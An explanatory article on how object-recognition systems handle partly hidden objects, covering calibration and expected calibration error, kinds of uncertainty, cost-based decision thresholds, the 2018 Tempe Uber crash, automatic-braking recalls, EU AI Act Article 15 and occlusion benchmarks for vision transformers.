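# Robustness of AI in production: calibrated uncertainty and the recognition of partly hidden objects

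## Recognising objects, hidden parts and what a confidence score means

Object recognition means naming what a camera image shows. Self-driving cars need it to find pedestrians, and factories use it to find faulty products. A recognition system in production, meaning one whose output people or machines act on every day, works with images that nobody selected for it. Pedestrians may be standing behind parked vans, and products may be lying on top of one another. Robustness is, broadly, the ability to keep working under such conditions. An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong. Partly hidden objects test both robustness and uncertainty estimates, because no model can recover the missing information with certainty from the image alone. The system must either recognise the object from the visible part or indicate that it cannot.

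### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier is a model that assigns one label to an image, out of a fixed list. The classifiers in this field are nearly all neural networks, and the last layer of such a network produces one raw score per label, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual way of turning them into confidences, the softmax function. For $K$ labels with scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the value for label $k$ is

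$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The label with the highest value is the classifier's answer, and that value is its confidence. If cat, dog and rabbit have scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer is "cat" with a confidence of 0.84.

Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 also give 0.84 for the cat, although all three are far lower. An image that matches none of the labels well can therefore still get a high confidence. Softmax ensures that confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. According to *Uncertainties we can rely on*, an explainer from the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, one still cannot simply read them as probabilities.

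A detector does more than a classifier because it finds the objects in an image and gives each a box as well as a label and a confidence score. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes spatial uncertainty (where the object is) from semantic uncertainty (what it is). A detector can also miss an object entirely, in which case there is no confidence score to check.

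### What an occluder removes and what it adds

Partial occlusion occurs when something in front of an object, the occluder, hides part of it from the camera. For example, a suitcase might hide all of a cat except its ears, its eyes and the tip of its tail. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) introduce the problem in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* with photographs of a cat and a suitcase, a cat behind another cat, and a cat behind a boot.

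The suitcase removes evidence by hiding the paws, the body and most of the coat. It also adds patterns, such as straight edges, a handle and a leather texture, that can raise the score of a wrong label. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes the reverse case, in which a cat hides part of a vehicle. Units in the network that respond to fur become active and distort the network's response to the vehicle. A mask without texture activates fewer such units.

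Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, separated the effect of hiding part of an object from the effect of the occluder's pattern. They tested a classifier for 196 types of car, trained only on unobstructed pictures, on cars partly covered by uniform gray or by cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. At a given occlusion level, every occluder hides about the same amount of car, so differences in accuracy come from the occluder's pattern. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than smoke or plain gray did. Maps of the image regions that drove the network's response help explain the difference, because the response stayed on the visible car under gray masks but often moved to the occluder under foliage and rubble. The comparison may understate the effect of the pattern, since gray patches were also absent from the training pictures.

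A remedy for one effect may not help with the other. Zhu and colleagues tested a network with an added memory that fills in incomplete patterns. When plain masks hid parts of the objects, the memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8%. When real objects hid them, the combined system reached 46.0%, below the 50.0% of an ordinary version of the same network. These networks are small and old, but the result is a reason to check what hid the objects in any occlusion test.

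The occlusion level is the share of the object that is hidden, but researchers measure it in different ways. Kassaw and colleagues use two bands, up to 50% and above 50%. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports results in bands of 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80%, and adds a finer test in which a black rectangle covers a growing part of the box around the object. That test concerns the direction an object faces, not its label. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the rectangle grew to 40% of the box, then to 70.8% at half, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. A band labelled "above 50%" thus mixes mild cases with much harder ones. Gijzen and colleagues measure the share of the whole image that is covered, not the share of the object, so "60% occluded" does not mean the same thing in every study.

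Kassaw and colleagues use the term "diffuse occlusion" for cases where an object is viewed through gaps in something like a fence or leaves. Such an occluder may hide only a modest share of the object but still break up its entire outline.

### Robustness and its yardstick

A model can lose accuracy on partly hidden objects without being fragile. If a suitcase hides all of an object except a patch of brown fur, even a perfect model must sometimes guess what the object is. Kassaw and colleagues therefore count a model as robust to occlusion when its accuracy does not fall much faster than the loss of evidence requires.

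Nobody can compute how much accuracy must be lost when part of an object is hidden, because that would take an optimal model, so researchers use people as the benchmark. If people can still name the object, the visible part must contain enough evidence, and a model that fails on the same image has failed to use it. Kassaw and colleagues tested twenty volunteers and excluded the two weakest. The rest averaged 94.7% accuracy on unobstructed objects, 86.2% in the lower occlusion band and 80.0% in the upper one. By this measure, a drop of about 15 points is not a sign of weakness in a model. The best models in the study did modestly worse than people.

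Human accuracy is an imperfect benchmark. It sets only a lower limit on what is possible, because a better observer might succeed on an image where people fail. It also depends on how researchers score the answers. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, participants reached 93.3% on vehicles that were mostly 60–80% hidden, but the researchers had excluded 5,359 of 25,000 typed answers that matched none or more than one of the five vehicle categories. Counting all of these as errors lowers the figure to roughly 73%. That would be too harsh, because the participants did not know the five categories, while the networks chose among only those five. People's true margin over the networks lies between the margins these two figures give.

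### Calibration

Accuracy describes how often a model is right. Calibration concerns whether its confidence matches that frequency. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's label, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this for every $p$, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), gets round the difficulty by sorting $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

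$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a detector gives 100 answers at 0.9, of which 72 are right, and 100 answers at 0.6, of which 58 are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
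| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.10. Most of it comes from the answers with 0.9 confidence, which a user would be most inclined to act on. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.18 here.

The formula uses the absolute value of each difference so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If 78 of the answers at 0.6 had been right, the detector would have been too cautious in that bin and too confident in the other by the same amount. Its average confidence and overall accuracy would both have been 0.75, but the ECE would have been 0.18. Comparing averages over all answers is therefore a weaker test than the ECE.

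A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. They attribute the larger network's overconfidence to training, because once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can lower its training error score further only by raising its confidence. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

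A model can also be calibrated and nearly useless. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, imagines ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that answers "cat" with 0.7 confidence every time. The model is right seven times in ten, so its ECE is 0, even though it cannot tell one animal from another.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In Pavlovic's worked example, nine answers in five bins give an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same answers give about 0.18, if each bin includes its upper edge. Large test sets reduce this effect but do not remove it, and a small difference in ECE between two models may come from the binning alone.

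A more serious problem for hidden objects is that ECE averages over images of every kind. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 about fully visible objects and 20 about partly hidden ones. If 76 of the first group and 4 of the second are right, 80 of the 100 answers are correct and calibration looks perfect, but accuracy on the partly hidden objects is only 0.2. For this reason, *Uncertainty estimation*, from the Lamarr Institute, a German machine-learning centre, recommends that an estimate should also follow the model's actual quality on each input.

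### Two sources of uncertainty

Low confidence can have different causes. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, helped popularise the distinction between two of them. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because the input lacks information, so a better model cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

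Posit (2018), a maker of data-analysis software, gives the example of a mountain bike with only its front wheel, fork and head tube in view, which looks much like a unicycle. If seven in ten such views belong to mountain bikes, the best possible model labels them "mountain bike" with a confidence of 0.7 and is wrong three times in ten. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training images will not reduce it. A model that has been trained on very few unicycles may also be uncertain about one in full view. That uncertainty is epistemic, because more images would help. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect training data, while aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to leave a safety margin.

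Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something more can reduce it. For the half-hidden bicycle, looking from a step to the side would be enough.

Researchers usually classify the uncertainty caused by occlusion as aleatoric, and some experimental evidence supports this. In the pedestrian detector of *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019), the aleatoric estimate for box size rose with occlusion, while the epistemic estimate showed no correlation with it. But an occluder also adds visual patterns, and a model may be uncertain or overconfident because its training data didn't include that kind of occluder, such as a particular type of fence. That part of the uncertainty is epistemic, so a single image of a partly hidden object can involve both kinds.

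Theorists dispute whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be cleanly separated. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how the field uses the two terms. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither description. It is not aleatoric, yet no amount of data of the kind met in use removes it, while a single observation of another kind does. As a rough illustration, if a fixed camera always faces the same side of a crate, a million more pictures won't reveal the label on the back, but one look from behind will. The two terms are still useful as long as one asks which further observation would help.

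Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was built on. Fraunhofer gives the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and domestic cats. Given a jaguar, it may well answer "cat" with very high confidence, because softmax makes the probabilities of its two labels add up to 1. Occlusion can also be a distribution shift. Kassaw and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both trained their models on unobstructed objects and tested them on hidden ones. A calibration error measured on unobstructed objects is not guaranteed to hold for hidden ones.

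### Four answers to where robustness should come from

- Better general models: a model that recognises ordinary images more accurately should also recognise hidden objects more accurately, as Kassaw and colleagues found across the models they compared.
- Methods built for occlusion: the model should deal with the occluder explicitly, as in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), where at each position in the image either an object model or an occluder model is active.
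- Calibrated uncertainty with the option to abstain: the confidence should be reliable enough for the system to decline doubtful cases and pass them on, for instance to a doctor when a diagnosis network has low confidence.
- A surrounding system that stays safe: recognition will sometimes fail, so other sensors, cautious planning and human checks should keep a failure from causing harm.

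## Why deployed systems are judged by their mistakes

Average accuracy is a reasonable way to compare two models in a laboratory. People who rely on a system every day also need to know how many mistakes it makes, in which situations, and how serious the consequences are, none of which average accuracy shows.

### What an average leaves out

A system that is right 99.9% of the time and makes a million decisions a day makes 1,000 mistakes a day. That may be tolerable for sorting parcels, but not for deciding whether a car brakes. Cutting the error rate tenfold would still leave 100 mistakes a day.

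Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose that 10,000 of the million images show mostly hidden objects and that 900 of the 1,000 mistakes occur on them. The error rate is then 9% on those images and about 0.01% on the rest, while overall accuracy is still 99.9%. Some clustering is unavoidable, since the volunteers tested by Kassaw and colleagues also made more mistakes as more of the object was hidden. The same software will get much worse results in a factory where products arrive in heaps than in one where they arrive in single file.

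Poor visibility is another hard case. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving software from October 2024 to March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, the software allegedly failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance and to warn the driver.

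Repetition makes clusters of errors worse. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so if one misreads a scene, the others probably will too. Successive camera frames also show nearly the same scene, such as a van in front of a person. If the software has a 1% chance of missing that person in one frame, its chance of missing them in two consecutive frames may be close to 1%, rather than the 0.01% expected if the errors were independent.

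High accuracy can be worthless when the important cases are rare. If one image in 10,000 contains a hidden person, a program that always answers "no person" is 99.99% accurate but misses every hidden person. Elkan (2001) writes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when all labels but one are rare, the decision-tree program C4.5 often simplifies its tree until it gives every example the common label.

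### The cost threshold

Elkan's remedy is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, whatever the likeliest label is. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is in the car's way, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for nobody, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to brake for a person. Right decisions cost nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is cheaper when

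$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

Collecting the terms with $p$ on one side gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the best policy is to choose the more likely label. Accuracy relies on the same assumption because it weights all mistakes equally.

Suppose a camera detects a shape half hidden behind a parked van, and there is a 2% chance that it is a person. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed person as a loss of 1,000, the car should brake whenever the chance of a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake here, although "no person" is by far the most likely label. Over 1,000 such views, 20 of them with a person, the two simplest policies compare as follows.

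| Policy | Right decisions | People missed | Needless stops | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always drive on | 980 | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Always brake | 20 | 0 | 980 | 980 |

The policy with 98% accuracy does about twenty times as much harm on average as the one with 2%. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. At a probability of 2%, braking is the better choice as long as a miss does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless stop.

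Costs are harder to quantify than they look, and Elkan shows how easily people measure them from inconsistent starting points. A well-known set of German credit data came with a cost table in which refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1. The two entries should be equal, because the bank keeps its money in both cases. Stopping likewise takes time whether or not anyone is behind the van, so $C_{\text{miss}}$ should be the harm of driving on minus the cost of stopping.

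The harm from a mistake can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so it can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably genuine. For a car, a needless stop is more dangerous with a lorry close behind, and a miss does more harm at high speed. A single fixed threshold is therefore a simplification. The formula also allows for only two actions. Adding the option of passing the case on, with its own penalty, leads to Chow's rule for abstention.

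### When the probability is wrong

The threshold helps only if the estimated probability is about right. Suppose the true probability of a person behind the van is 0.02 but the model estimates 0.0005. The estimate is below 0.001, so the car drives on. Based on that estimate, the expected loss is 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for braking, but the true expected losses are 20 and 0.98.

This error doesn't change accuracy, because the most likely label is "no person" at either probability. It also barely raises the expected calibration error (ECE). If one answer in 100 is wrong in this way and all the others are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is about 0.0002, which most engineers would consider excellent.

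Other calibration errors are harmless here. A model that outputs 0.3 when the true probability is 0.6 is badly calibrated, but the car brakes in both cases. An error changes the decision only when the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold. When misses do great harm, the threshold is low, so calibration matters most near the bottom of the scale. Checking it there takes a fair amount of data on half-hidden shapes, and pictures of people in full view would not help. Among 200 views of such shapes, about four would be people if the true probability were 0.02, and probably none if it were 0.0005.

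The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, makes the same connection between calibration and decisions. With a calibrated model and enough representative data, it explains, users can set the threshold directly from the costs and need not search for a good one by trial. (Its example has costs of 1 and 5 and gives the threshold as 1/5. Elkan's formula gives 1/6.)

Even a well-trained model can make an error like the one behind the van. If the van hides so much that the image contains no information about whether someone is there, the best estimate is the base rate, the share of such vans that have a person behind them. If the training pictures came from roads where this share was one in 2,000, a well-calibrated model reports a probability of 0.0005. Outside a school the share might be one in 50, and the right answer for an identical image would be 0.02.

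Elkan proves how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. The result is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. If $b$ is the old base rate and $b'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Putting in 0.0005 for $p$ and $b$ and 0.02 for $b'$ gives 0.02, as it should. The correction assumes that somebody knows the new base rate and that nothing else has changed, so hidden people look the same in both places. Both assumptions may fail when a car enters an unfamiliar neighbourhood.

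### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Nothing blocked the view of the woman, unlike that of the pedestrian in the 2026 robotaxi collision in Santa Monica. The Tempe case is useful because the record shows, to a fraction of a second, how the software's wrong labels led to a wrong action.

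The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet, and tracked her until the car hit her. The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

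| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
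| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each change of label thus erased the evidence that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because of the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle". Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it detected the person continuously and kept the label "pedestrian" throughout.

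The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second at this point, because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and it no longer could. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

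The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, which favours Volvo, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, obtained a similar result on a test track with a moving dummy.

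The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the labelling errors, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, rarely looked at the footage from its driver-facing cameras, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs as further factors.

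The timeline suggests that better recognition would have made a difference, since a stable label and a preserved tracking history would have given the software several seconds to brake. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history when labels changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and remove the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This evidence comes from Uber itself, and because the company made the changes together, the simulation cannot show how much each contributed.

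The NTSB's investigators expected an experimental system to make labelling errors, and they seem right to have criticised Uber for having too little in place to catch them. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare, so human operators become a weaker safeguard as the system improves.

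### The price of a false alarm

Uber's one-second delay was a bad solution to the real problem of false alarms. If a car stops whenever the probability that somebody is ahead exceeds 0.001, then in cases just above that threshold it stops about 1,000 times for nobody for each time that somebody is there. Passengers will not put up with many such stops, and the drivers behind may not react in time.

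In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their automatic braking could engage too early. According to Hyundai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the front-camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months, including four in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. The repair is new software whose timing and following distance are closer to what drivers expect. It presumably brakes later in some situations, which leaves less time when the obstacle is real.

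Six weeks later NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas and required nothing of Tesla. The complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and related driver-assistance functions, which are separate from Tesla's emergency braking. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead and often with shadows on a sunny road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

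Neither case gives a reliable value for $C_{\text{false}}$, because many drivers never report a needless slowdown and Tesla complaints rose when the subject was in the news. Most false alarms in these records did no physical damage, but a few led to a crash, so the average harm is probably low but the worst cases are serious. The Tesla result also depended on a driver who could override the car by pressing the accelerator, and a robotaxi has no driver to do this.

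False warnings do further harm when a person has to act on them. After many false warnings, a driver may start to ignore all warnings, including true ones. If drivers respond to only half of the true warnings, each true warning prevents half as much harm on average. A designer who counts only the annoyance of each false warning will therefore set the warning threshold too low.

Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Reducing both requires a model that better distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 half-hidden shapes are people. A model that assigns each shape a probability of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but the car makes 980 needless stops. If a better model could narrow the 20 people down to a group of 50 shapes and correctly assign the rest a probability near zero, the car would make only 30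 needless stops and still miss nobody. How much a model can improve this way depends on how much the visible part of each shape reveals.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum figure. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must also declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, and systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults.

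The requirement of consistency over the whole lifecycle is helpful because it also applies after release. The duty to declare accuracy is weaker than it may appear, because a provider could report a single average over all images without telling the buyer how the system performs on partly hidden objects. How useful the declaration is will depend largely on which metrics regulators and standards bodies decide are relevant.

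The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as certain uses in recruitment or law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. A hospital's diagnosis network may well qualify, but a camera that sorts out faulty biscuits normally would not. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act turns some of its broader ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems.

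None of these duties is in force yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Article 2 of the Act exempts AI in road vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of the high-risk duties, including Article 15. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules under vehicle law. Automatic emergency braking falls under the EU's General Safety Regulation and the technical rules of UN Regulation 152, according to *International Brake Recall Monitor May 2026* (2026) from the trade publication The Brake Report. Since 7 July 2026, every newly registered car and van in the EU has needed emergency braking that detects pedestrians, according to the same publication's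 *International Brake Recall Monitor July 2026* (2026).

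## Better general models as the remedy for occlusion

To miss fewer people and also make fewer needless stops, a car needs a model that recognises more from the same picture. The most direct way is to use a better general model, meaning a network for ordinary images with no special method for handling hidden objects. Supporters of this approach regard occlusion as one difficulty among many, and believe that whatever makes a model better on clear images also makes it better on occluded ones.

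A factory that switches to a stronger general model doesn't have to predict what will hide its products, and it may also get better results in poor light or from unusual angles. If better general models also handle occlusion better, a ranking of models by their accuracy on unobstructed objects should stay about the same when the objects are partly hidden. Engineers can test this, and if it holds, a buyer could choose a model from its ordinary accuracy figures.

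### How a vision transformer copes with missing patches

Many of the strongest general models are vision transformers. In the older design, the convolutional network, each unit uses fixed weights to combine values from a small neighbourhood of the image, so information from distant parts of the image comes together only after several layers. If a suitcase lies between a cat's ears and its tail, those layers mix the suitcase into the result.

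A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. It represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer through a calculation called attention. For each patch $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors. The update for patch $i$ is a weighted sum of the values of all patches:

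$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from the same softmax function that turns a classifier's scores into confidences. The formula has no term that penalises distance, so a patch on the cat's ear can take as much information from the tail, on the far side of the suitcase, as from the patch next to it.

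Suppose an image has four patches, two showing the cat and two showing the suitcase. If the ear patch has a score of 3 with each cat patch and 0 with each suitcase patch, softmax gives weights of about 0.476 for each cat patch and 0.024 for each suitcase patch. The suitcase fills half the picture but contributes only about 5% of the update. The formula does not guarantee these scores, however. The network has to learn which patches belong together, and a striking texture on the suitcase could still receive a large weight.

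Naseer and colleagues drew attention to this ability in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). According to Kassaw and colleagues, Naseer's team found that transformers outperformed convolutional networks under occlusion, and suggested that attention shifts weight from the hidden parts of an image to the visible ones. Kassaw and colleagues plotted the attention weights for a photograph of a mostly hidden tiger. The visible parts of the tiger gave weight to one another, and the tiger stood out clearly from the background and the occluder. Such maps show that a transformer can separate an object from an occluder, but they don't measure how often it does.

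### Pretraining on masked images

Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large general collection of images, before engineers adapt the network to a particular task. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) describes a form of pretraining that resembles occlusion, called masked image modelling, in which the training program hides a large share of an image's patches and the network learns to reconstruct them. One method, MAE, reconstructs the raw pixels. Another, BEiT, predicts a code for each hidden patch, chosen from a fixed set that a separate network learned beforehand. These codes preserve less fine detail than raw pixels do.

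Training a network to reconstruct heavily masked images should help with occlusion for two reasons. First, to reconstruct a cat's hidden flank, the network must learn what usually goes with the visible ears and tail. This is close to amodal completion, which means inferring the hidden part of an object from the visible part. Second, the network has already trained on incomplete images, so missing patches are less of a distribution shift.

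In masked pretraining, the hidden patches are blank or absent, whereas a suitcase in front of a cat adds edges and texture that could belong to an object. The network has to distinguish these from the cat. Masked pretraining therefore prepares a network for the evidence an occluder removes, but it is less clear that it prepares the network for the patterns an occluder adds.

Yeasmin and colleagues got mixed results when they tested how well networks identify the direction an object faces, rather than what the object is. They used 31 pretrained networks from 10 families without further training. For each photograph, they ranked 162 computer-generated views of the same object by how closely the network's internal features for each view matched those for the photograph. A good network ranks views from nearly the right direction at the top.

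When less than a quarter of the object was visible, DINOv2 networks lost the least performance compared with full visibility. BEiT and the original vision transformer, which was trained on labelled images, were among the families that lost the most. DINOv2 relies mainly on self-distillation, in which one network learns to match another's output on different crops of the same image. A crop also shows only part of an object, which may be why this training helps. DINOv2's training includes a masked-patch task too, so the result isn't evidence against masking itself. A large MAE network ranked only about 13th on average but was the best choice for 30 of the 125 objects on real photographs, more than any other network.

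Size was a poor guide to performance in this test. On real photographs, a DINOv3 network with 21 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 0.777 out of 1, while a DINOv2 network with 1.1 billion scored 0.771, a difference within the statistical noise. If "better" just means bigger, these results don't support the view that better general models are the remedy for occlusion. Many training methods also encourage a network to respond the same way to an object whichever way it faces, which helps with naming the object but hurts in this test.

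### The IRUO study

The broadest direct test of the view is Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), by Kassaw and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026. They took videos in which each object was already labeled with an occlusion level, and cut the objects out of the frames to get about 88,000 images in 23 classes, such as parrot, zebra and tiger. They used different objects for training and testing, so a network could not succeed by memorizing particular objects.

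Kassaw and colleagues compared 14 combinations of network and training method. The networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned them, or continued their training, on the 23 classes using only unobstructed objects. Any success on hidden objects therefore had to come from general ability and not from practice with this collection's occluders.

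For the comparison with people, the researchers drew 552 images from the test set, eight for each class at each occlusion level. They left out small and blurred images so that occlusion would be the main difficulty. Each of the 20 volunteers labelled 200 images, using menus that narrowed from broad groups, such as animals, to a single class, so nobody had to remember all 23 labels. About seven people saw each image, so the researchers could compare volunteers on the same images and identify the two whose results they excluded.

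| | Not hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 14.7 |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 16.8 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 20.1 |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 6.0 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 23.9 |

Swin-B is a transformer from 2021 that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images, made little difference here. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT-B is a version of the original vision transformer. CompositionalNet, from *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, is a network built to handle occlusion.

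Swin-B with Mixup came close to human accuracy, trailing people by 0.7 points on unobstructed objects, 2.5 points in the lower occlusion band and 2.8 points in the upper one. With 184 images at each level, a gap of 2.5 points amounts to about five images. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that there is still a little room for improvement. To check whether fine distinctions between classes had held people back, they merged classes such as parrot and poultry into a single bird class, but the gap hardly changed.

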